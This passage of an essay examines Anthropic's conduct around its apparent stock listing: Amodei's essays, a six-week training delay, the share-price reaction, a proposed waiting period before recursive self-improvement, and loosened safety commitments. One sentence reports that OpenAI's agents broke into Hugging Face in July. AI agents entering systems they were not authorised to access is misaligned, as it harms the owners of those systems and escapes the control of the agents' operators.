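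The timing also has other explanations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and days before the September essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The November essay appeared when Democrats were about to take control of Congress, which made new legislation more likely. The essays would also have been an odd way for Amodei to sell shares, since investors were paying for fast growth, and Axios had suggested in June that some might discount the shares because of Anthropic's public purpose.

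His motives are probably mixed, and outsiders can't separate them by reading his essays. What Anthropic does is better evidence.

On the day of the second essay, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others, including senior leaders, were following. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. No law or rival had forced Anthropic to act, so it went further on its own than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus.

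Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened and were up almost 16% by the close. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the stock market makes caution impossible. The shares were already recovering from their fall, and rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Some buyers may have taken the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be. Six weeks is also a short delay, and customers can keep paying for the existing models in the meantime.

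Amodei proposed a legal speed limit that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days. The shorter wait makes commercial sense, because a company that waits alone falls behind, but it is also what Amodei's critics would predict.

Many of those critics work on AI safety. On the day of Anthropic's debut, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon was one of the speakers. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe laboratory. Politicians and rivals weren't won over either. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside the company.

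Anthropic's history as a private company gives evidence for both sides. Early in 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits for autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. It evidently kept that commitment even though doing so harmed the company. According to *AI, at a Crossroads*, the government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned Pentagon contractors from using Claude.

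Anthropic had loosened other commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, implied that the company would pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the original policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. In October 2024 the company replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and the rating group SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The post argues that every later step came at a higher valuation.

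All of that happened before Anthropic had public shareholders, so the quarterly pressure that critics of listing fear can't have caused the changes. Rising valuations may have encouraged them, but so may competition or a better understanding of the risks. OpenAI faces the same pressures, though it has no daily share price to protect.

There is little evidence from after the listings. SpaceX has been public for six months. Musk welcomed Amodei's September call, but SpaceX's finance chief told analysts in October to expect roughly twice as much capital spending in the fourth quarter as in the third. Much of the capacity this pays for may go to customers like Anthropic, so the increase doesn't prove that SpaceX is training its own models faster. Anthropic has been public for less than three weeks. It says it could extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It would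 then have to explain the longer delay to investors around the time of its first annual results as a listed company.
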